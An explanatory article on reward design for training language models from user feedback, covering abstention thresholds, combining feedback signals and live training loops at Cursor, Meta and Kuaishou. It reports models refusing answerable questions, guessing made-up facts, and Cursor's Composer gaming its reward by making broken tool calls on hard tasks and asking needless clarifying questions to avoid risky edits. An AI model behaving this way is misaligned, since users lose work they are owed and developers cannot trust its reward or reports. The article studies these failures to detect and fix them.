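The threshold rule treats each decision as final, but an autocomplete system can wait for the next letter. In the Meta study *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) trained models to account for this.

Suppose someone has typed "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they". The system gains 1 point for each letter it saves the user, but loses 0.4 for each letter the user has to read and 0.1 for the interruption. A correct completion scores 1.1 and a wrong one scores −0.9, for an average of 0.1, so the threshold rule favours suggesting a word. After one more letter, however, the system will know the word and can score 0.5 by completing it. Waiting is therefore better, since suggesting now averages only 0.35, even with a second try after a wrong guess.

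This advantage disappeared in more realistic tests. With simulated users who accepted every correct suggestion and never made typing errors, the best reinforcement learning method did no better than a fixed rule that showed any suggestion with a probability above 30%.

The researchers then measured how much suggestions slowed nine people typing on a keyboard. Looking at a correct suggestion delayed them by about 9 milliseconds and looking at a wrong one by about 50. Given those delays, the fastest policy was to show a suggestion every time. Chitnis and colleagues note that real users don't want this, so a reward based on typing speed leaves out something users care about.

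### Why models guess at facts

The same rule applies to factual questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make up answers partly because the usual tests reward guessing. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". With b at 0, the threshold is 0, so any guess with a chance of being right is better than declining. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing made-up facts.

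"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties.

Kalai and colleagues' argument shows what the scoring rewards, but not how much of the guessing the scoring causes. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence by training the same model with different rewards. They used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more probable.

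With a two-level reward, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1. If a group has one wrong answer and one "I don't know", both earn −1 and the model learns nothing from the difference. With a three-level reward, "I don't know" earns 0, which is above that group's average, so the model becomes more likely to decline. If the group instead has one correct answer and one "I don't know", the model becomes less likely to decline.

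The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a test of factual questions, when given retrieved documents. The threshold follows from the rewards.

| Training | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-level reward | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-level, declining earns −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Three-level, declining earns 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
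| Three-level, declining earns +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The two-level reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated declining, which is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument. The three-level reward, which gives 0 for declining, halved wrong answers compared with the two-level reward but lowered correct answers by 3.7 points. Accuracy fell more in some tests without retrieved documents. For example, another model, Qwen2.5 7B, went from 22.7% correct before training to 18.6% after training with the three-level reward, averaged over four sets of questions.

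### Who should set the threshold

Wei and colleagues recommend a reward of 0 for declining because it gave the best result when they subtracted the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones. That measure gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the good of a correct one. Raising the reward to +0.5 lowered the share of correct answers by 6.1 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 3.6. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Someone checking a drug dose would probably prefer the higher reward, while someone brainstorming gift ideas would not.

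Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to build the real harm of errors into a test, because that harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. So they want the threshold stated in the prompt. A model could then follow whatever threshold the user or the application sets.

Without special training, models don't reliably decline questions when their confidence is below a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 75%, telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made the models decline slightly less often. The threshold had little effect even when Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct, so poor estimates of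 their own accuracy can't be the only problem. Moon also reports that Kalai and colleagues later tested four frontier models. These declined more often at higher thresholds, but at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than a model that declined every question.

Earlier attempts to train models to follow a stated threshold also failed. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced one failure to the division step in GRPO. Suppose a group has four right answers and four wrong ones. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and GRPO turns them into +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, but GRPO subtracts the average of −4 and divides by the standard deviation of 5, which again gives +1 and −1, so the larger penalty makes no difference. It can affect training directly only in groups that contain right answers,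 wrong answers and refusals, and these were rare.

The researchers removed the division, but large penalties from high thresholds could then dominate training. They therefore gradually scaled down all the rewards for high-threshold questions, which leaves the threshold unchanged. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model declined about 49% of questions, up from 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The user can therefore control how cautious this model is, but at the highest setting its accuracy was still below the 90% target.

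A separate model can also apply the threshold, much like the filter for code suggestions. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a selector to judge answers from Qwen3-14B and compared it with a filter based on that model's own confidence. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selector let the system answer 30.9% of questions instead of 20.2%, and the share of wrong answers among these fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On another dataset, without adjustment, the selector scored worse than declining every question.

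Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train four versions of the answering model, with three runs of each, but which version did better varied from run to run. They used scaled-down penalties from the start, which He and colleagues found can make it harder for a model to learn when to decline. That may partly explain the unclear results, as may training on only 504 questions.

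### How over-refusal shows in the data

A model that declines too often can look more reliable, since its share of wrong answers falls. Wei and colleagues compared their three-level reward with R-Tuning, which trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions that it got wrong in all of 256 attempts. They tested both models on school mathematics problems, which neither had trained on. The original model solved 83.0% of the problems and declined 0.7%. After R-Tuning, wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 6.4%, but the model declined 91.3% of the problems and solved only 2.4%. About a quarter of the answers it still gave were correct, so it had not limited itself to the problems it was best at. The model trained with the three-level reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

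Reinforcement learning can also lead to over-refusal, and Moon cites a case from 2026 in which a model ended up declining everything. Suppose a model starts out getting 20% of questions right, and a correct answer earns 1, an error earns −1 and declining earns 0. Answering then earns −0.6 on average, so training may push the model towards declining before it has learned which questions it can answer. Once every sampled response to a question is "I don't know", the rewards are all equal and give the model no incentive to start answering again.

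One way to detect over-refusal is to check how often the model is right when it does answer the same question. *CalibraRL* (2026) compares several responses to each question. If those that give an answer are usually correct, the model probably had no need to decline, and the method adjusts the reward for declining accordingly. Its preliminary analysis of unnecessary refusals left out questions for which every response was "I don't know", because there were no answers to check. A developer can test those questions by instructing the model to answer everything. When Moon did this, the 12 models got between 35% and 61% of questions right. They had declined 91% on average, so they must have declined many that they could have answered correctly.

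Users of a product can provide similar evidence. If people often rephrase a declined request and then like the answer, the model probably should have answered the first time.

### Declining for other reasons

So far, the model has declined because it might be wrong. But if a user asks for a threatening letter to the supplier, the model may be able to write one the user would like. With a 95% chance of approval, it would write the letter under the threshold rule. Refusals required by the developer's policy therefore need a separate reward, based on the judgement of someone other than the user. This reward should penalise both writing forbidden letters and refusing to write acceptable ones. If the developer rewards every refusal in the same way, the model may learn to refuse difficult questions as well as forbidden ones.

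A request can also be unclear, as when a user asks the assistant to "chase the order" and two orders are late. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, an assistant with a 60% chance of choosing the right order averages 0.2 by guessing. Asking which order the user means might raise that chance to 90%, for an average of 0.8, or 0.7 after subtracting 0.1 for the user's time. But if the developer scores the question as an ordinary refusal, it gets 0, and guessing scores higher.

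The reward for a question should depend on what happens after the user replies. It should also account for the user's time, since ignoring it would encourage needless questions. The developer also needs to check that the model goes on to complete the task, because a model can ask questions to put off work that might earn a penalty, and Cursor's Composer did learn to avoid risky edits.

Finally, a model can give part of an answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that "sometime in autumn" may be better than an invented birthday. For the late order, the assistant might say that the supplier promised delivery in March without naming a day. This reply doesn't clearly fit a reward with only three levels, so the developer must count it as correct, wrong or declined, or add a fourth level.

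## Combining the signals in one training run

Suppose an email assistant's log for one month contains 100,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users, 5,000 edits and 2,000 comparisons by annotators. Each signal has its own loss, but all of them have to train the same policy. The developer can fit one reward model to the whole log, fit a separate reward model to each signal, train on the signals one after another, or train the policy directly on the sum of the losses.

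### One reward model for all the signals

Each signal has a formula for its probability given the reward, r. The developer can therefore look for the reward function that makes the entire log most probable, which means maximising the *joint likelihood*. If an edited draft and its original count as a preference pair, the loss is

−Σ log σ(β_like · (r − τ)) − Σ log σ(β_edit · (r_edited − r_original)) − Σ log σ(β_pair · (r_chosen − r_rejected))

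The first sum is over the liked drafts. A dislike uses the same formula with r and the user's threshold τ swapped. The rationality coefficients β determine how far each signal moves the reward.

Every signal has to fit the same r, so one signal can supply information that another lacks. If likes place a long draft 0.5 points above the users' threshold, and comparisons place a short draft one point above the long one, the short draft must be 1.5 points above the threshold, even if no user has rated it. Skalse and colleagues' proof that complementary sources leave less ambiguity applies most directly here. They also suggest collecting feedback in several environments to reduce the ambiguity further.

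Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* that Mehta and Losey trained a single reward model for robots on two or three types of feedback, including demonstrations and preferences.

A wrong formula for one signal distorts the shared reward. If users tend to click "like" as they leave, a joint model may learn that goodbyes make an email better. The developer would have no separate score for likes with which to find the cause.

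### One reward model per signal

Training a separate reward model on each signal keeps errors in one signal from affecting the other reward models. The developer then trains the policy on a weighted sum of the models' scores, as Meta did with helpfulness, safety and users' heart reactions, and can change the weights without retraining the reward models. The developer first needs to put the scores on a common scale, because doubling every score from one model has the same effect as doubling its weight.

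A weighted sum lets a high score on one signal make up for a low score on another. Suppose draft A has an accuracy score of 0.2 and a 0.9 probability of a like, while draft B has an accuracy score of 0.9 and a 0.3 probability of a like. With equal weights, B scores higher, 0.60 to 0.55. If the weight on likes rises from 0.5 to 0.6, A scores higher, 0.62 to 0.54, although its facts are probably wrong.

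A constraint prevents this trade. The developer could require an average accuracy of at least 0.8 and train the policy to maximise

like score + μ · (accuracy − 0.8)

raising μ whenever average accuracy is below 0.8 and lowering it when accuracy is above. Some drafts can still fall below the line, because the constraint applies to the average. To rule those out, the developer would have to check each draft.

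*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not been peer-reviewed, also describes a compromise between the two designs, in which one reward model learns to score qualities such as helpfulness and safety separately.

### Six types of feedback in simulation

Metz and colleagues trained separate reward models on six types of feedback. Four were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The other two were descriptions, which give a value to a whole group of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between two such groups.

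The ten environments were six simulated bodies learning to move, a robot arm task and three driving tasks. Programs produced all the feedback, using the true reward and policies that were already good at the task. Each type of feedback had about 10,000 examples. The reward models for ratings and descriptions learned to predict the given number, while those for the other four types used the Bradley–Terry loss. For demonstrations, each pair was an expert's run and a random one.

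Both types of descriptive feedback generally produced the best policies, although demonstrations did best in Swimmer, where a jointed body learns to swim. Other types matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments, so comparisons may not always be the best choice, but the ranking depends on how the programs produced the feedback. Each description was the average true reward of a group, which few people could calculate, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be hard to collect from people. Every type also had the same number of examples, even though a demonstration takes a person much longer than a rating.

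The researchers mostly simulated mistakes by adding random noise to the rewards before generating feedback from them. Descriptions were most robust to this noise in HalfCheetah, a running task. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy, particularly with corrections. The researchers suspect that it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to pairs that were almost equally good.

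They then combined the six reward models by averaging their predictions or by giving more weight to the more certain models. The combination matched the best single type in HalfCheetah, but in Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average single type and sometimes did worse. Preliminary tests suggested that a few well-chosen types work better than all six.

Choosing those types could be difficult, because reward models that matched the true reward more closely did not reliably produce better policies. In the Humanoid task, some policies performed nearly as well as the expert even though their reward models matched the true reward poorly. A developer would therefore need to train policies with different combinations and compare the results.

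Adding more types of signal can also bring little new information. The survey analysed HelpSteer3, a dataset in which annotators compared, scored and commented on answers. Binary preferences captured most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference, and scores and comments added only a little. That test favours binary preferences, since the target was itself a preference. Comments still helped explain the size of a score and why annotators disagreed.

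### Training in stages

A developer can also train the policy first on the signal that shows it what to do, then on signals about how good its attempts are. An early example is *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). Each policy first imitated an expert playing one of nine games. An annotator then compared clips of about 1.7 seconds, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning improved the policy. In most experiments, a program with access to the game's score took the annotator's place.

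Demonstrations and preferences compensated for each other's weaknesses. An untrained policy reaches so little of a difficult game that comparing clips of its play teaches it almost nothing, while a policy that only imitates can't do much better than the expert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, policies trained only on preferences made no progress. In Q\*bert, a policy that started from demonstrations did better with 1,100 comparisons than a policy without demonstrations did with 6,800. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

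Adding preferences beat imitation alone in seven games according to the paper's abstract, and in eight according to its results section, which names Private Eye as the only exception. Preferences seriously hurt performance in that game unless the researchers also created pairs that ranked the expert's play above the policy's early attempts. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, a racing game that the expert played relatively badly.

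The stages overlapped because Ibarz and colleagues kept the expert's moves in the training data throughout, along with a loss that kept the estimated value of those moves above that of the alternatives. They also rescaled the learned reward every 100,000 steps because reinforcement learning was very sensitive to its size.

For the email assistant, the developer could train the policy to imitate the 5,000 edited drafts, then use DPO on the 2,000 comparisons and KTO on the 100,000 thumbs ratings. Each loss would suit its data, and testing the policy after every stage would show where a problem began. The order matters because later training can erase what the policy learned earlier. A KL penalty measured from the policy at the end of the previous stage would limit this forgetting, or the developer could train on the most reliable signal last.

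### Adding losses that act on the policy

The developer can instead use all three losses at every step:

w_edit · (imitation loss) + w_pair · (DPO loss) + w_thumb · (KTO loss)

This needs no reward model, and no signal is trained last, when it could erase the effects of the others. But equal weights don't give the signals equal influence. Imitation raises the log-probability of an edited draft with a strength of 1. KTO's strength is greatest when a draft is at the reference point, and even there it is only 0.025 with λ at 0.1. One edited draft therefore has at least 40 times the influence of one liked draft, and the 5,000 edits together have more influence than the 100,000 thumbs. Misra and colleagues got mixed results from adding imitation and DPO losses, which is a reason to test the weights on each kind of task.

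*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines two signals from the same user message. The system trains OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on whatever follows each response, which may be a user's reply or the result of running a tool.

Another language model, the judge, reads the response and what followed it, then votes good (+1), bad (−1) or neutral (0). The system can take several votes and use the majority. The response counts as good if the user says thanks or moves on, bad if the user repeats the request or asks for a change, and neutral if the user's reply is unrelated.

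When the reply shows what the assistant should have done, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences. The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates how probable each word of the original response would have been with it. (Strictly, the calculation uses tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The training signal for each word is

vote + log( π(word | request and hint) / π(word | request) )

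Suppose the user replies that an email is too formal, and the judge votes −1 and writes the hint "Use a friendly, informal tone." If the hint lowers the probability of "Dear" from 60% to 20%, the logarithm is −1.10 and the total is −2.10. If it raises the probability of the correct order number from 90% to 95%, the logarithm is 0.05 and the total is −0.95. Training pushes "Dear" down more than twice as hard as the correct order number, but it pushes both down. With a vote of −1, a word gains probability only if the hint makes it more than 2.7 times as probable.

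Wang and colleagues tested the system with a language model playing a student who wanted help with maths homework without appearing to use AI. The same language model scored how well the assistant's first answers suited the student. The original version of the paper gives these average scores for a 4-billion-parameter assistant:

| Training signal | Before training | After 8 updates | After 16 updates |
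|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hints only | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Hints took longer to work because many replies contain no clear correction. Votes alone barely helped. The score for a simulated teacher who wanted specific, friendly comments on homework rose from 0.22 to 0.90, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*.

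The current version of the paper makes the hint signal more conservative by limiting the size of each logarithm and comparing several likely words at each position instead of only the word in the response.

The simulated users had consistent style preferences and complained when the assistant ignored them. Real users also change their minds or add requirements. The judge's instructions count every request for a change as negative, so the user who wanted a vegan version of a pasta recipe would lower the reward for the first recipe, even though it answered the original question. The experiments also used eight GPUs, which would be expensive for one person's assistant.

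### A live test in a video recommender

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), by the OneRec team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, compares a reward model, direct user signals and a hybrid of the two on real users. OneRec-V2 has an advantage over an email assistant because it recommends existing videos and can record how long people watch each one it shows.

The user signals come mainly from watch time. The system compares each view with the same user's earlier views of videos of similar length, since watching for 30 seconds means something different for a short clip than for a long film. Views in the top quarter of a training batch earn +1, explicit dislikes earn −1, and everything else earns 0. The hybrid scores new recommendations from the policy with the reward model, which combines several goals, and scores videos people have already seen with the user signals.

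The table shows changes from the previous system, OneRec-V1, on Kuaishou's main app and its Lite version.

| Measure | Reward model | User signals | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app, main | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Time in app, Lite | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Watch time, main | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
| Watch time, Lite | +0.503% | +0.172% | −0.398% |
| Likes, main | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.010% |
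| Likes, Lite | +7.798% | +4.008% | +6.267% |
| Comments, main | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |
| Comments, Lite | +11.284% | +3.958% | +7.002% |

Training on the reward model alone increased likes and comments more than training on user signals alone, which increased time in the app more. The OneRec team concludes that a hybrid of the two gives a better balance with little loss, and the results for time in the app and likes support this. But the hybrid did worse on watch time than either signal alone, and on the Lite app watch time fell below the old system's level. The table gives no margins of error, so the small differences in time in the app may not be real. All three versions also use a new model design, which accounts for part of their improvement over OneRec-V1.

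The team also had to limit the effect of dislikes on videos that the system would hardly ever recommend, because a few of them could overwhelm thousands of other signals. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the push against a disliked video is proportional to 1 divided by the probability of recommending it, so a video with a 1% probability gets a push of 100. The team limited this to 1 divided by the probability of *not* recommending the video, or about 1.01.

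### Weighting 100,000 thumbs, 5,000 edits and 2,000 comparisons

If a single reward model gives every item in the email assistant's log the same weight, thumbs have 93% of the total. Suppose the developer wants to know whether a cheerful sign-off improves an email, half of the rated drafts have one, and, for simplicity, every item in the log bears on this question. A like for a draft with the sign-off, or a dislike for a draft without it, counts as a vote in favour. So does an edit that adds the sign-off, or a comparison in which the annotator chose the draft that has it. The votes in favour are 60% of the thumbs, 20% of the edits and 25% of the comparisons.

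Thumbs give the sign-off a lead of 20,000 votes. Edits reduce the lead by 3,000 and comparisons by 1,000, leaving a lead of 16,000 votes, or 15% of the total. The reward model will learn to prefer the sign-off, even though most edits and comparisons went against it.

To weight the votes by reliability, the developer asks experts to judge a sample of drafts carefully. Suppose thumbs agree with the experts 55% of the time, edits 80% and comparisons 75%. For independent votes that are right with probability p, the best weight is log(p / (1 − p)), which gives 0.20 for a thumb, 1.39 for an edit and 1.10 for a comparison. These weights would also be the values of β in the joint likelihood if the better draft always scored one point higher.

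The developer can also weight the signals by type, so that thumbs, edits and comparisons each get a third of the total weight. The table sets the weight of one thumb to 1.

| Weighting | One edit | One comparison | Thumbs' share of the total | Net vote for the sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 1 | 1 | 93% | +15% |
| By reliability | 6.9 | 5.5 | 69% | −4% |
| By type | 20 | 50 | 33% | −30% |
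| By type and reliability | 138 | 274 | 7% | −50% |

Reliability weights narrowly reverse the result, but thumbs still make up more than two-thirds of the total. The example also shows a problem with the assumption that errors are independent. If they were, and each thumb were right 55% of the time, 100,000 thumbs would split very close to 55% to 45%. A split of 60% to 40% suggests that something else affected many users in the same way, such as a habit of clicking "like" at the end of a conversation.

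Shared errors don't average out, and they make large datasets less valuable than they look. Survey statisticians estimate how many independent answers a set of n related answers is worth with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between any two answers. If ρ for the errors is only 0.01, then 100,000 thumbs are worth about 100 independent ones, 5,000 edits about 98 and 2,000 comparisons about 95. Giving each type the same total weight is then nearly right, before adjusting for reliability.

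Letting the fitting procedure estimate each β from the log itself would make things worse in this example. Compared with treating every signal as random, treating only thumbs as informative improves the log-likelihood by about 2,014, while treating only edits and comparisons as informative improves it by 1,225. The procedure would therefore select the first option and treat edits and comparisons as random. A real log covers many questions, so the outcome would be less extreme, but the largest group of signals would still have an advantage. Using the experts' sample to estimate β avoids this, much as Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from feedback on rewards that were already known.

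Large weights are risky because they magnify mistakes. With the weight in the last row, one careless comparison cancels 274 thumbs. Sampling comparisons more often during training has a similar effect to increasing their weight, but a large model that sees the same 2,000 pairs repeatedly may memorise them. The developer can cap the weight and test the trained model on edits and comparisons it has never seen.

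### When a user likes an answer that an expert corrects

Suppose the assistant writes that the supplier owes a 10% penalty for late delivery. The user likes the draft, but a lawyer later changes the figure to 2%, the amount in the contract.

The two signals can both be right. The like means that the draft was above the user's threshold, and the correction means that a better draft exists. If the threshold is 0.5, rewards of 1.2 for the original and 1.5 for the corrected version fit both signals. But a draft that demands five times the correct amount could be worse than sending nothing. In that case, the like was a mistake because the draft wasn't good enough to send.

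If the like scores +1 and the correction −1, they cancel, and the policy learns nothing about the penalty or the tone. Bayes' rule works better for one like and one correction. If a like is twice as probable when the draft is sound, and the lawyer's correction is 12 times as probable when it isn't, even starting odds become 6 to 1 that the draft is unsound. But if ten users like drafts with the same mistake, the same calculation gives odds of about 85 to 1 that the 10% figure is right, even with the lawyer's correction included. None of those users checked the contract, so their likes shouldn't count as ten independent pieces of evidence about it.

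In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) study what to do when two sources conflict because the developer's assumptions about at least one of them are wrong. Multiplying the probabilities can fail badly, because every possible reward makes at least one source look very improbable. Rescaling the products then turns small differences between bad explanations into a confident answer.

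Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually chosen cheap ones. The options are $1 for nine hours, $2 for five, $6 for two and $9 for one. The $9 flight fits what she says, and the $1 flight fits her past choices. Averaging the rewards inferred from each would select the $2 flight, but any of the four could be the best, depending on how Alice weighs time against money. They would have the assistant keep all these possibilities open and ask Alice before booking.

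Their method looks for rewards that would lead to behaviour between the two extremes. It should still let the assistant act without asking when the sources agree. They tested it only in a small artificial environment, and found that every method traded off caution against usefulness. If the sources agree on the wrong behaviour, a method that relies on their agreement won't detect the error.

For the supplier email, the developer could show the user both versions and ask which one they would send. That takes the user's time, so it makes sense only when the answer would change the training data. Here the developer can probably resolve the conflict without asking, by relying on each person for what they know. The lawyer's correction would train the accuracy score, and the like would train the tone score. The developer could also require a minimum accuracy before likes count, so that even many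 likes couldn't make up for a wrong penalty.

Transferring the like to the corrected draft would be riskier, since the user may have liked the email because it demanded 10%. If the lawyer had also replaced a friendly greeting with a formal one, the user, who knows the supplier, would be the better judge of that change. The developer therefore needs to split the lawyer's correction into separate changes before deciding which should override the like.

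## Running the loop on live users and catching its failures

Training a model on its users' reactions creates a loop, because users then react to the new version and the developer trains the next version on those reactions. If the reward favours a bad behaviour, each version shows more of it, which gives the next round of training more examples to reinforce. The developer therefore has to find errors in the reward while the loop is running.

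### A new Composer every five hours

When a programmer describes a change, Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code to carry it out. Developers usually train such models in simulated environments, which can reproduce a computer closely. Jackson and colleagues explain that the programmer who gives the instructions and reacts to the results is much harder to simulate, and that training on real sessions makes this unnecessary.

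Each cycle starts with a *checkpoint*, or saved version of the model, that programmers are already using. Cursor collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it and converts their reactions into rewards. It uses the rewards to update the model, then runs the updated version through tests, including the company's own CursorBench. If the tests show no significant regressions, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

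This speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions, and Jackson and colleagues warn that old data would add another problem. Suppose programmers find Composer's explanations too long, and an update shortens them. Training on complaints about the previous version would still push the model towards shorter explanations, even if the new ones were already short enough.

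Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an *A/B test*, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Edits stayed in the programmer's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, a rate of 80% for edits that stayed would rise to 81.8%, and a rate of 10% for dissatisfied follow-ups would fall to 9.7%.

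These are small gains for one comparison, but Cursor can run the cycle several times a day. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, and part of the fall in complaints may come from faster responses instead of better code. The share of edits that stay in the code would also rise if Composer stopped attempting difficult edits, which it learned to do at one point.

### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

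Composer has to call tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example in which a call was invalid, such as a command with the wrong format. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those examples never received a negative reward.

Broken calls spread even though the developer had removed them from the training data. The likely reason is that when training lowers the probability of failed attempts, the probability of other responses rises. On a hard task, a broken call was one of the responses that training never made less probable.

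Discarding these examples also hides the damage. Suppose Composer completes 90% of 60 easy tasks and 20% of 40 hard ones, for a total of 62 out of 100. If it instead makes a broken call on every hard task, it completes only 54, but its success rate in the remaining data is 90%.

Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns −1, an attempt with a 20% chance of success averages −0.6. A broken call now always earns −1, so even an attempt that will probably fail has a better average reward.

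In the second exploit, Composer learned to respond to risky tasks by asking the programmer to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. Cursor had used a similar incentive on purpose in Tab, where showing nothing earns more than a suggestion that programmers will probably reject. Cursor also wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But Composer's reward function had no point at which asking again became worse than editing, and without a correction the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply.

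Cursor noticed the problem because it was monitoring how often Composer made edits. Cursor then changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, although Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula. The reward alone might not have revealed the problem, since a model that avoids penalties gets a higher average reward. The developer therefore needs to track how often the model acts, separately from its reward.

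Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking riskier but also harder to hide. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real programmers notice that their work isn't getting done, so each exploit becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible for coding, where a person often finds out within the hour whether an edit works. It's less convincing when users can't see the failure, or when they enjoy the behaviour that causes it. Coding may also become harder to monitor through user feedback, since Jackson and colleagues expect models to work for hours between messages from the user. Users would then give feedback less often, but on finished results.

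### Why Meta kept user signals out of the reward

Meta uses a process called CharacterFlywheel to train chat characters that people want to talk to, a less definite goal than finishing a coding task. Nie and colleagues describe eight versions deployed between August 2024 and April 2025, or about one a month. Meta ran a seven-day A/B test of each, typically giving the new version to 10% of traffic and the existing one to another 10%.

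The tests measured *engagement breadth*, the average share of periods in which a user engaged with the characters at all, and *engagement depth*, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Seven of the eight versions improved on the previous one, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Meta did not use likes directly as a reward for these versions. Nie and colleagues found four biases that made models trained to predict user signals unsuitable for reinforcement learning. In a small study, however, models that predicted thumbs-up and continued conversations ranked successive versions much as the annotator-trained reward model did.

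The first was delayed feedback. When a user asks a character for help planning a trip, the character may ask a useful question about dates, then write a full itinerary. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the itinerary but not to the question. The model learned to prefer giving long answers over asking questions, even when a question had made the answer possible.

Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. This rewards flattery, much as Meta's earlier heart classifier rewarded messages containing "bye".

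The third bias arose because the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image requests. Suppose half of all messages are role-play, of which users like 3%, and half are image requests, of which they like 1%. A classifier that recognised only the type of request would rank a liked message above an unliked one 63% of the time, counting ties as half. It would look better than chance without having learned anything about the quality of the answers.

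Finally, the models relied too much on the mood of earlier turns. If a user had already written "you're so funny", the model predicted a like largely because of that message rather than the response it was supposed to judge.

The policy can exploit the first two biases directly by writing longer answers or adding a friendly ending. The other two add a bonus that depends only on the type of request or an earlier message, so it cancels out in methods such as GRPO, which compare several answers to the same prompt. However, a classifier that has learned mainly from context may give almost random scores to the answers themselves. A policy could also steer later messages towards uses that get more likes.

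Annotators avoid several of these problems because they compare two responses to the same conversation. Meta can also choose which conversations they see, filter out pairs that differ greatly in length or emoji use, and keep the annotators' instructions consistent from month to month. Nie and colleagues say this control is why annotators' preferences remain the main reward.

The company gains that control but gets a less direct measure of engagement, because annotators judge responses in conversations they didn't take part in. It then uses the A/B tests to check whether real users agree.

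### When version 12 scored too well

A reward model trained on annotator data can also give the loop misleading results. Before each release, Meta calculates a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new version's response above the previous version's. A win rate of 50% means no improvement, and successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%.

Version 12 won 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. In the A/B test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth rose by 0.05%. Because breadth barely changed, depth is unlikely to have fallen because the new version attracted more casual users, who would lower the average even if no one used the product less.

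Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy into responses where the reward model was unreliable. Emoji use had also jumped around versions 11 and 12. Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and tries to keep the rate below 65%, ideally at 60%. The next three versions followed this rule, and engagement improved again.

The rule is useful because it flags unusually good scores as suspicious. But the exact limit is based on a few releases and one prominent failure, so another developer would need to find its own. A win rate also measures only how often the new response scores higher, not by how much, so a version could stay below 65% and still be much worse in the cases it loses.

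Reward models also become outdated as the product changes. Meta's September 2024 model predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in its own batch of data but only 57.5% in December's, where guessing would get 50%. A model trained on data that included the December batch predicted 74.2% of the December choices. On conversations in which annotators themselves chatted with the character, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 51.3%.

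Fresh conversations helped the policy too. Meta trained two versions from the same checkpoint, one on prompts from the latest model's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier models' conversations. The version trained on newer prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. This result supports keeping data on-policy, as Cursor tries to do, although Meta's cycle was far slower.

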